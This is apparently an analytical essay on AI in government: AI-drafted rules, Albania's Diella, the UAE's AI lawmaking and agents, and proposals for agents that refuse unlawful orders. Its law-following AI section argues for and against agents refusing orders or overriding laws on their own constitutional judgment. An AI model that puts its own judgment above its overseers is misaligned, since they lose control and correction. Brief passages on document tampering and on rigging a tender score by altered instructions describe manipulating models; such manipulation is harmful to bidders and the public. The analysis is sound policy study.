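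The failed demonstration is weak evidence against doing this now, because it used a 2025 model and a few keywords. Models have improved since then, as GPT-6's success with tax forms showed. Ascher, who criticizes the department's plan, thinks language models can do useful work at each stage of rulemaking, including arguing against the agency's own proposal. He compares them to junior lawyers, whose drafts a senior colleague must review properly. An agency should therefore generate no more text than its staff can check, and reviewers should see the prompts, because a model asked to justify a repeal will usually produce a justification.

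Better models will make fewer errors, but the regulations they draft will still contain policy choices. Suppose an official asks Gemini for a rule on pipeline inspections, and the draft requires one every seven years. That interval affects how many leaks go unnoticed and how much operators pay. An official who is proofreading may see only a plausible figure in a clear sentence and miss the choice, in which case the decision is machine-made, even if seven years is a sensible interval.

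The official could instead ask for the likely costs and leaks at intervals of three, five and seven years, choose an interval and explain the choice in a dated note. Gemini could then draft the rule using that interval, and the official could reconsider the interval after reading the comments. This would take longer than 20 minutes, but probably much less time than writing everything by hand. If the agency put the note in the public record, a court could see who had chosen the interval and why, without asking the official to testify.

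## Albania and the United Arab Emirates: governments that give AI an official role

American officials still put their own names on regulations that AI helps to draft. In September 2025 the Albanian government went further, at least in its publicity, by presenting an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has given AI a less prominent title but more government work. It has set up an office for AI-assisted lawmaking and plans to run half of its government services on AI agents.

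### From chatbot to virtual minister

Albania's digital agency, AKSHI, launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where citizens apply for official documents. The name comes from the Albanian word for sun, and the chatbot appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Anticor.world, 2025). Diella helped issue about 36,600 digital documents in its first months, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*.

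On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama told a meeting of the Socialist Party that the AI system Diella would join the new cabinet. He said it would assess every bid for a government contract and make Albania a country where tenders were "100% free of corruption", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). According to early reports, the system would choose the winners, and ministries would hand over their procurement decisions step by step. Under that plan, the award of a contract would have been a machine-made decision.

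The legal documents made Rama responsible for Diella, but they did not give Diella the power to award a contract. Albania's president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet by decree. The 12 September decree appointing Rama also made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence, and the 15 September cabinet decree repeated this. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reports that the president's office described this responsibility as a specific function of the prime minister.

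Parliament approved the government on 18 September. Rama gave some of his speaking time to a recorded video of the avatar, arguing that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, the avatar said in the video that it had been hurt by critics who called it unconstitutional, and promised decisions free from favouritism and corruption. BiEPAG's *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* (2025) dismissed the launch as a staged spectacle that fitted Rama's style of rule.

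### What Diella has done in tenders

There is no sign that Diella has decided a tender. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, the head of Albania's procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". The agency had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*. Specifications normally come before the software, so most of the procurement system had probably not been built yet. Diella also had no staff or budget of its own.

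Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. That seems a fair description of the chatbot, which appears to have helped people get documents.

The government made new promises on 17 November 2026, when it presented a more centralised model of procurement. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) reported that Rama said everything would go through Diella. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which he said would appear soon and work on a range of procurement processes. Kashta's account from two months earlier makes it unlikely that Diella was already handling everything.

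According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama said that people would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". A company that lost a tender could go through every page.

A check after the award would be a real improvement on a process that ended with Diella's decision, but it would not make the award a machine-supported decision. The award would be machine-supported only if an official could study the system's ranking and choose another company before anyone signed the contract. A losing company that finds a mistake also needs someone with the power to correct it, preferably before the winner starts building the road.

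### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they held that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. They also said the decrees had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

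The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November. It found that it had no jurisdiction on the grounds available to the deputies, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports, and did not rule that an AI minister was constitutional.

Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court can hear. The judges considered three of them, all covered in the court's notice, which Epoka e Re printed in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

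The court can review general rules made by public bodies. But the passages in the decrees applied only to the prime minister whom the president was appointing and did not by themselves create new powers or a new institution, so the court could not review them as general rules.

The court can also settle disputes over whether one state body has interfered with another's powers. The judges accepted that such a dispute might exist even if the bodies involved denied it. However, a group of deputies could bring the case only if the decrees had harmed one of the group's own powers, and the 39 deputies had not identified one. The president might have interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament, but none of them had much reason to sue, because Rama had asked for the virtual minister and his party held the majority in parliament.

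The court can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it held that the decrees had not appointed Diella to one, whatever title they used. Diella was a software platform that could not act independently and had no legal personality, meaning it could not hold rights or duties of its own. It was also not a ministry, according to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), because it had no organisation, property or separate legal responsibility.

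The court's last point makes sense if the decrees gave Diella no powers, although it may look circular. The deputies complained that a program could not be a minister, and the court answered that the rules about ministers did not apply because Diella was a program. If Diella had no powers, it did not hold a minister's office, and the court would have had no reason to check whether it was qualified for one. The deputies could not get a ruling on whether the government may keep calling the program a minister.

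### What the court said about public power

The court declined to decide the merits but set out some principles for public bodies that use AI. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The body or official given a power by the constitution or a statute keeps it and remains responsible for anything done through the tool.

Suppose a ministry seeks a contractor to repair a road, and Diella ranks the bids. Under these principles, the award is still the ministry's decision. If a bidder complained, the minister would have to answer and could not refer the bidder to Diella or AKSHI. A federal judge in New York took a similar position when she refused to treat ChatGPT's answers as separate from the American government, which had used them to cancel grants.

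The court also required a clear and foreseeable legal basis, especially where the output may affect people's rights or duties. Public bodies must provide human oversight, protect personal data and prevent discrimination. They must be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

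These conditions would help the losing bidder, but it is uncertain how far they bind anyone. The court had already found that it could not hear the case, so a later court may treat them only as guidance. They also do not settle whether an official provides enough oversight by approving the top-ranked bid every time without reading the others.

One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had considered too much. In this judge's view, it was enough that the passages concerned an individual and were not general rules. The deputies had not brought a dispute over powers or a challenge to an official's eligibility. The judge wrote that a court may choose which legal provision applies to a request but may not change what the request is about. The practical worry is that if the court has already ruled on claims nobody made, it may later turn away someone who wants to make them.

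Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have decided the merits and struck down the passages. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that an AI system cannot do that job. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that they also thought the title conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so refused to treat it as a matter of image or political taste.

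The majority could reply that the decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, so parliament had a person to question and dismiss. This works for the decision to set up the system. It is less convincing for an individual contract award, because a prime minister cannot know why a program preferred one bidder to another. The dissenters' argument is strongest if Diella begins to choose winning bids. In October 2026 it was still only a chatbot that the government planned to use in procurement, and the court's description of it as a tool for processing tender data referred to that plan.

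### Who controls the system

AKSHI runs Diella along with much of the state's other digital infrastructure. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest. They suspect AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the officials allegedly took bribes in return. The investigation was still going on in November 2026, when Karçanaj, by then the former director, reported to prosecutors under a court order. Vanguardia's report found no indication that anyone had used Diella to commit an offence.

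The investigation matters to the plan for Diella even if everyone involved turns out to be innocent, because the people who choose Diella's instructions, update its software and store its records can take bribes. Rama had argued for an AI minister on the grounds that, unlike an official who compares bids, it could not be bribed.

A small change would be enough. Suppose two companies bid for the road repairs, and price counts for 60 per cent of the total score and quality for 40 per cent. A formula determines the price score. A language model reads each company's technical plan and gives it a quality score.

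| | Price score | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| Company B | 70 | 95 | 80 |
| Company B, with slightly different instructions to the model | 70 | 89 | 77.6 |

Company B wins with a quality score of 95 and loses with 89. An operator could lower the score that much by telling the model to be stricter about a type of equipment that only Company B uses, without changing the tender law or the published weights.

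Company B could use Rama's manual check to confirm that 60 per cent of 70 plus 40 per cent of 89 makes 77.6. To find the manipulation, it would need to know what instructions the model had received and whether they had changed since the last tender. An independent auditor could then run the bids again with the old instructions, but only if AKSHI has kept them and the exact version of the model, and if someone outside AKSHI can access the records. Kosovo 2.0 has objected that Diella's source code is not open to independent experts. With a language model, the instructions and records may matter more than the code.

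When officials award contracts by hand, a company that wants contracts from ten ministries may have to bribe people in all ten. With a single central system, it may need to bribe only one person with the right password. But a central system can also be easier to audit, because the evidence is in one place and every bid goes through the same steps. Which effect is larger depends on whether the auditors are independent of the operators. Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority, so the prime minister is responsible for both Diella and the agency that runs it.

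Defenders of the government can point to the prosecutors' work. An academic interviewed by *The New York Times* acknowledged the scepticism but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation, according to Alfapress. That is a good sign for Albania's institutions, but it does little to support the case for Diella, because human prosecutors uncovered the alleged scheme.

### The Emirates' office for AI-assisted lawmaking

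The UAE's cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, said that AI would make lawmaking faster and more precise. The office is supposed to map federal and local laws and link them to court rulings, official procedures and public services. AI would then track each law's effects and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to cut the time needed to prepare laws by up to 70 per cent.

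The map could be the most valuable part. It could show officials which services to check on the day a law changes, and people would still choose the rules. Nobody made that check for Australia's job seeker payments.

Suggesting amendments is a different task. A system that monitors employment might notice that small firms break a rule on rest breaks more often than large ones. It could suggest more inspectors, lower fines or an exemption for small firms. If the office receives only the draft exemption, it may not notice that there was a policy choice to make. The same could happen with AI-drafted regulations in the United States.

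Several academics criticised the plan in the Financial Times report *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). Vincent Straub of Oxford University warned that language models invented things and were not reliable enough. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens this objection. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School thought the government seemed to want AI as a kind of co-legislator. Better models strengthen his objection, because officials will have fewer reasons to question a good draft.

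The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders were less alarmed. In *AI-Generated Law* (2025) they pointed out that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre had already passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. The councillor who proposed it revealed this only after the vote. The council still made the decision, because its members could read the text and reject it, but they should have been told where it came from.

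A federal law in the UAE gets less independent review. The cabinet prepares the bill and sends it to the 40-member Federal National Council. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half the members, and an electoral college chooses the rest. The council can propose changes or reject the bill, but the president can still enact it with the approval of the Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers. If the cabinet's staff miss a bad choice in an AI draft, the council may notice it but cannot require a correction.

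Rapid amendment can also make a law harder to follow. If a law changes every three months, an employer who learned the rule in January may be breaking it by May. Each change can still satisfy rule continuity, which allows lawful amendment. The government could reduce this problem by letting the AI suggest amendments at any time but enacting them only on a few fixed dates each year.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed also announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Like Diella, it received a place among ministers. The word "advisory" makes the legal position clearer than Albania's title did, because ministers can take advice from a machine without giving it any of their powers. Only records of their meetings could show whether they actually disagree with it.

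### Half of government services in two years

In April 2026 the UAE government announced that it would run half of its services on agentic AI within two years. An agent can handle a whole application, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to fill in the form.

When a shopkeeper applies to renew a business licence, an AI agent could read the application, fetch the shop's lease from another department and find that the two addresses differ. It might then ask the shopkeeper about the difference, accept the newer address or refuse the renewal. The earlier steps are routine, but a refusal could close the shop. Unless the law specifies what to do, whoever wrote the agent's instructions has probably made that choice for every shopkeeper with the same problem.

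The UAE government says agents will make services faster and more efficient. A shopkeeper who now loses a morning to an office visit would benefit considerably, since agents can also work outside office hours. Critics of automated government worry about people whom an agent misunderstands. This worry is particularly serious in the UAE, where almost nine in ten residents are foreign nationals. Many of them need a valid permit to live and work there, and none of them can vote to change how the government runs its services.

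The target date is April 2028, but progress towards it could be misleading if "half" is counted by number of services. A ministry with ten services could move the five least popular ones to AI agents and report that it had reached the target, even if those five received only 2 per cent of all applications. If it instead moved a single service that received 60 per cent of applications, it could report only a tenth. The share of applications that an agent finishes without an official would show much more clearly who is deciding, as would the number of refusals and how many of them officials later reversed.

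### Who could stop each system

Diella and the Emirati systems answer to very different institutions:

| | Albania | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A losing bidder can challenge an award, but the deputies could not get a ruling on the virtual minister | People can challenge some official decisions, and the Federal Supreme Court can review federal laws when an emirate or another court brings the question |
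| Parliament | Can restrict the system by law or vote the government out, though Rama's party has the majority | Can debate bills and ask for changes, but cannot block a law |
| Executive | The prime minister can withdraw the system | The cabinet and the rulers can withdraw the systems |
| Operators | AKSHI can switch Diella off or change its instructions | The agencies and their suppliers can do the same with the systems they run |

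In both countries, the people who launched the system can act fastest, but they are also the least likely to want to, because stopping it would mean admitting that a celebrated project had failed. The UAE may well correct a technical fault sooner than Albania would, since its cabinet does not need to win over an opposition or wait for a court. But if the cabinet likes what the system does, a resident who disagrees has few ways to challenge it.

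More people outside the government can interfere with its use of AI in Albania than in the United Arab Emirates. The prosecutors could act against the people in charge of AKSHI, which the Constitutional Court had no occasion to do. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice AKSHI used for the avatar, sued the government in April 2026, saying she had agreed to appear as a digital assistant, not as a minister. If she wins, the government may have to stop using her face for Diella, but this would not affect the software or the plan to let it judge tenders.

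A losing bidder may eventually have a better case than the deputies had, because it could point to a contract it had lost and ask which official had compared the bids. It would have to prove only that the ministry had failed to use its own power to decide, not that Diella was a minister. The court's principles would help with that argument if the ministry had kept records of what its officials saw and did.

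Stopping a system also requires somebody to take over its work. Albania could switch off Diella's part in procurement immediately, because officials still run the tenders. If the UAE reaches its target and lets experienced staff go, it will be much harder to suspend an agent that wrongly refuses business licences. Shopkeepers will still need their licences renewed, and there may be nobody left who knows how to process them.

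## Proposals for AI that guards constitutional rules

The Emirati plan would have AI agents run government services. Other proposals would have AI keep government officials within the constitution. Such an AI would need a way to tell what the constitution requires, so it may end up deciding what the constitution means. Whether it can avoid this depends partly on what keeps a constitution in force.

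### Why storing a constitution is not enough

In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the case in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to ask why a law still applies long after the legislators who made it have died.

Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the test of valid law that officials share. The rule exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who don't. An older theory held that law consists of orders from a ruler whom people habitually obey. Hart tested that theory on an imaginary king, Rex, who dies and leaves the throne to his son. Under the older theory, the son's first order would not be law, because nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying him. Real legal systems have no such gap, because officials already accept a rule about who succeeds.

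Rule continuity therefore depends on people as well as texts. Anyone can find the Soviet constitution of 1977 online, but no court applies it. A rule-tracking tool could store every article of a constitution, but the constitution would still lapse if officials stopped treating it as binding.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should behave like officials who accept the law as binding. Such an agent would serve the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them.

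The proposal is mainly a safeguard against tyranny. Someone who wants to become a dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks, and some of them may refuse to help. If AI agents take over much of this work and simply obey, there will be fewer people who can refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. The warden wants to punish him for disrespect and forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not legally a person and the state may be immune. If the agent had refused to forge the note, the prisoner would have kept his sight.

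Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would translate particular laws into code, as French researchers have done with tax and benefit statutes. A law-following agent would instead read laws and judgments in ordinary language, compare an order with them, and refuse if obeying would break a law it had to follow. It would have to follow at least the core of constitutional and criminal law. The agent would have legal duties but no rights, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation. A government would have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before using it for sensitive work.

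AI companies already build ethical limits into their models. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate limit than values a company has chosen. Their argument is persuasive when the law is clear, but they leave open what an agent should do when it isn't.

The agent could rely on its own reading, but it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, much as American federal judges do when they have to guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a presidential pardon.

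Predicting how courts would rule at least ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind a president never reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent may refuse to follow one. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that designers must choose whether agents should follow a law's literal words or its purpose. Someone must therefore choose a theory of interpretation for an agent that refuses unlawful orders.

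### Delegation with limits, and a bot with a constitution

Administrative law offers ways to limit what a machine may decide. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems to expert agencies, which often know more than the legislators who delegate power to them and may pursue different goals. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo also proposes that AI systems give reasons and consider public comments, as agencies must.

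Caputo applies these lessons to the governance of AI itself, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. The lessons would also suit a treasury. An agent told to "pay each pensioner the statutory amount on the first of the month" has a clear principle to follow, but one told to "pay whomever the lawful president appoints" may have to decide who the president is. That decision is a good candidate for the matters that Caputo says nobody should delegate.

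Nathan Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, would give a machine more discretion. Schneider studies online communities, where the people who run the server usually hold most of the power, whatever the members want. He used to think the remedy was predictable software, with modules for elections or juries that members could combine. But these systems were hard to build, and people found ways to exploit their fixed rules.

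He now suggests, reluctantly, that each community could have a bot with administrator powers and a constitution in plain language. The constitution might set the vote needed to amend it and describe the community's values. The bot would work out how to apply it, and a supermajority of members could override the bot.

This might work well for a chat group, where a member who dislikes the bot's decisions can leave. Even there, somebody has to count the votes for an override and enforce the result. If the bot does both, the members' check on it depends on the bot. A state would need to give these jobs to someone other than the bot, because its citizens cannot leave so easily.

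### How language models interpret constitutions

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write Supreme Court opinions on abortion and affirmative action. Each model answered both questions under four instructions. When instructed to follow the original public meaning of the text, both models concluded that states could ban some abortions before a fetus is viable. When a longer version of that instruction stressed that original meaning often leaves gaps, which judges must fill with precedent and moral reasoning, both concluded that states could not.

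The two models agreed on all eight answers, but both reversed every one when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026) explain in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge must be open to argument without just siding with the more skilful advocate. A judge who abandons every opinion after hearing the usual objections has no settled view that others can rely on.

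The choice of model can matter as well. The Third Amendment restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. The two models disagreed about whether it stops the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house uninvited, because only one of them took the word "soldier" literally.

Coan and Surden conclude from this that AI can move a value judgement to a different person or an earlier stage but cannot remove it, a principle they call the "law of conservation of judgment". Ferrari Zumbini made a similar point about automated hospital waiting lists.

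In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten models newer than GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024), including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 110 Supreme Court cases that had each produced one majority opinion and one dissent. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models' answers matched the majority's 91 per cent of the time. This is impressive, but the decisions were already public, and the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

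The researchers then gave the models a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy, drawn from the judge's earlier opinions, and asked how that judge would decide. When the judge had dissented, the models' support for the dissenting side rose from 9 to 41 per cent. The models followed the instruction fairly well, but this also means that whoever writes the profile can change the answer in many close cases.

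Control of the documents an AI reads may matter even more. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing or extending it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5 per cent right from memory and 97.5 per cent with the correct documents. When the researchers altered the documents, for example by changing dates, it got only 14 per cent right, which is worse than guessing among four options, even though its instructions allowed it to disregard misleading material. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a newer one might notice more of the changes. A government should still assume that anyone trying to deceive its AI will start with the documents.

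A model's confident answer can also hide a real dispute about what a rule means. Hart's best-known example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but leaves other cases uncertain. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) considers whether such a rule covers an ambulance, and warns that a model may present one reading as a fact about the language and omit the readings the parties are arguing over. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that the models it tested matched ordinary people's judgements about legal wording moderately at best.

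### Two presidents and one treasury

In a hypothetical country, the constitution lets parliament remove the president "by a vote of two-thirds of its members". Parliament has 150 seats, but six are vacant. Ninety-seven members vote to remove President Mora.

If "members" means all the seats, removal needs 100 votes and Mora remains president. If it means the people who currently hold seats, removal needs 96 votes and the vice-president, Lind, has replaced her. Both claim the office. Lind dismisses Mora's ministers and orders the treasury, which an AI agent runs, to pay his appointees. Mora orders it to keep paying her ministers, and payday is in three days.

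| What the agent does | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Obeys Mora | Mora, because Lind's ministers cannot pay their staff |
| Obeys Lind | Lind, for the same reason |
| Freezes all payments | Whichever of them has rich supporters or a loyal army |
| Keeps existing payments going until a court rules | Mora, who has a working government in the meantime |

Nothing the agent can do is neutral, and predicting the court's ruling doesn't help much. If the agent gives Lind a 55 per cent chance of winning and therefore obeys him, he gets all the money even though he is almost as likely to lose. The payments could also influence the ruling, since judges may hesitate to remove a government that is already running the country.

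The agent also depends on the register of members. If someone alters it to show 146 sitting members instead of 144, removal needs 98 votes, and Mora wins on either reading.

Parliament could have prevented much of this. It could have replaced "two-thirds of its members" with "100 votes" and named the person who certifies the result. It could have listed the payments that continue whoever is president, such as pensions, hospital budgets and the wages of ordinary staff, and barred both claimants from funding new appointments during a dispute. It could have given the constitutional court ten days to rule. An agent could apply all these rules, and far less would then depend on whom it obeyed.

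Other questions are harder to settle in advance. Soldiers may have surrounded parliament during the vote. Mora may have replaced three of the court's judges the week before, perhaps unlawfully. Parliament could write a rule for each of these problems, but somebody would have to apply it, and the losing side could dispute that person's authority.

Hart thought that courts sometimes settle even the most basic constitutional questions without clear prior authority, and that they turn out to have had the authority if other officials accept the ruling. While officials disagree about who is president, the treasury agent cannot settle the question by checking whom they recognise, and its payments may help determine which side they join.

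### Four designs for the treasury

The country could have limited the agent's part in such a dispute when it designed the system. Four designs would treat Lind's order differently:

| Design | What happens to the order | What the machine controls | What the people who configure it control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | An official decides whether to pay, and the machine logs the order and the decision | The evidence available later | What the log includes and who can read it |
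| Warn | An official decides after seeing a warning that 97 votes may be too few | How the official first sees the problem | Which readings of the constitution produce a warning |
| Delay | The machine holds the payment until a human reviewer decides | Timing | What causes a delay, who reviews it, and what happens if nobody does |
| Refuse | The machine does not pay | The payment itself | Which reading of the constitution counts, and whether anyone can lift the refusal |

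Recording leaves the decision with the official, so it cannot block an unlawful payment. It can still deter an official who expects to face a court.

A warning may have little effect or almost decide the matter. The Wisconsin judge often departed from the machine's advice, while the Polish job counsellors hardly ever did. A treasury official with three days until payday may behave more like the counsellors. It would help if the warning gave both readings and the number of votes each requires.

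Even a short delay can amount to a refusal. If the review takes ten days, Lind's ministers miss payday. The choice of reviewer matters just as much, since a reviewer Mora appointed will probably rule for Mora. The design works best if both parties agreed on the reviewer before the dispute and the hold covers disputed payments on both sides.

### The case for refusal, and the objections

Records and warnings influence only officials who care about the law or fear punishment. Members of a government attempting a coup may do neither, especially if they expect immunity or a pardon. Delaying an action for review fails if they control the reviewer. An AI agent that refuses illegal orders could still stop a payment even if everyone it might report to has joined the plot. It would provide the check that a treasury clerk once could have provided by declining to sign. Prevention also matters because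 a court ruling months later cannot recover money that a president has already spent on a private militia.

This argument is strong if the agent correctly identifies unlawful orders and the plotters cannot reconfigure it, but neither is safe to assume. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves stress that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will follow the law.

An AI agent's mistake would also spread further than a clerk's, because every copy of the agent would probably make it at once. Clerks read an unclear rule differently, so some will pay and others will refuse, and no single misreading stops the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues worry similarly that a single district judge might change how every agent interprets the law. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

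Hart's theory, in which the rule of recognition is a practice that officials share, suggests a deeper objection. If agents do most of the officials' work, that practice will largely consist of agents following their instructions about what to accept as law. Someone with access to those instructions could then change who counts as president within days, without amending the constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026), which concerns the documents that companies use to shape their models' behaviour, asks which changes to such a document are permissible and which are fundamental revisions that need a higher threshold. Any change to a treasury agent's instructions about who holds office should need at least the majority required for a constitutional amendment.

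Refusal can also be too strict. Participants at the 2025 workshop noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes be able to act when the law is doubtful, and that legal systems may need some disobedience to develop.

These objections count much less against a narrow power to refuse. If Mora orders the agent to move the pension reserve into her private bank account, the order is unlawful whether or not she is still president, so the agent can refuse it without deciding who is president. Lind's order to pay his ministers is lawful only if he is president, so the agent should hold that payment and send it to the reviewer.

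Even the narrow power has a limit. Mora's allies might win a majority in parliament and pass a law that lets the president use the pension reserve as she sees fit. The agent could then refuse her order only if it concluded that the law was unconstitutional.

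## Why a human should decide: theories of legitimacy and authority

If an AI agent at the treasury refused to obey a law because it had concluded that the law was unconstitutional, it might be correct and still lack the authority to decide the question. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what that authority requires. Some say it requires a lawful grant of power, while others say it requires good results, reasons that the public can examine, or a person who can answer for the decision.

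Two example decisions help to compare these views. In the first, a pension office calculates a retired bus driver's pension. The law gives her 1.5 per cent of her average salary for each year of contributions. With 34 years and an average salary of 30,000 euros, she gets 0.015 × 34 × 30,000 = 15,300 euros a year. In the second, a child protection service must decide whether to take a four-year-old boy from his parents after a nursery worker notices bruises. The law allows removal if a child is likely to suffer serious harm and removal is best for the child.

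### Authorisation: who gave the machine this power?

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) defends automation with doctrines that American courts already apply to government agencies. Coglianese and Lehr see almost no legal difficulty when a machine only supports a decision, because officials have always used research. They concentrate instead on systems whose output determines an individual case or a general rule.

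Congress may delegate power if it supplies an intelligible principle, and courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the "public interest". A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr infer that if such vague principles are lawful, a precise objective function must be too.

Courts are more suspicious when Congress delegates power to private companies, which have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr answer that an algorithm optimizes only for the goals that officials set, and that officials can reject its output or switch it off. They compare it to a thermometer, arguing that a food-safety official who uses one to decide how to store fish has not delegated any power to it.

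Individuals also have a right to due process, the procedure that government must follow before it takes something away from them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that an automated decision can pass this test if errors are rare enough. In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a system in which appeals reversed 3.3 per cent of decisions, while other courts have objected to error rates of about 50 per cent. There is no clear line between these rates. One court called a rate of 18.96 per cent "slight", but a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67 per cent as high.

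Reversals also understate errors, because many people never appeal. Suppose officials decide 10,000 pensions and get 600 wrong, and half of the people affected appeal and win. The reversal rate is then 3 per cent, half the actual error rate. If tests showed that a program got 4 per cent of cases wrong, it would look worse than the officials, although it would make a third fewer mistakes. Coglianese and Lehr suggest delaying the effect of an automated decision so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can compare the two rates.

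The thermometer analogy fits the pension case much better than the boy's. Everyone agrees what a temperature is, whereas a score for the boy's safety combines forecasts about his parents with somebody's choice of which harms to count. The argument about control is also dated. In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr assumed that algorithms could not write the content of a rule from scratch, so people would have to supply the options. Language models can now draft the whole rule. The two also thought that officials keep ultimate control if they have to sign, but Polish job counsellors had that kind of control and hardly ever used it. Coglianese and Lehr can answer with their own warning that legality depends on how an agency uses a system, and a court could then ask whether the official's control was real.

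Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask why Congress may give agencies power at all. The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and does not provide for agencies that make rules, enforce them and judge disputes. The usual justification is practical: a legislature cannot manage a complicated world in detail, and agencies have experts who can adapt. Calo and Citron argue that agencies "throw away expertise and discretion with both hands" when they buy systems their staff cannot understand or adjust, and that they then lose this justification, since Congress could hire the software company directly.

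Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits tend to expose the worst systems, and that most of their cases come from states rather than the federal government. They also accept that an agency could hire people who understand its software and might then become more expert by automating, but after two decades of failures they doubt it. They want agencies to adopt technology only where it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agencies' power. The pension office could meet this condition, because its staff can check the multiplication and change the program when the law changes. A child protection service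 that relied on a score nobody there could explain would give up the judgement it exists to provide.

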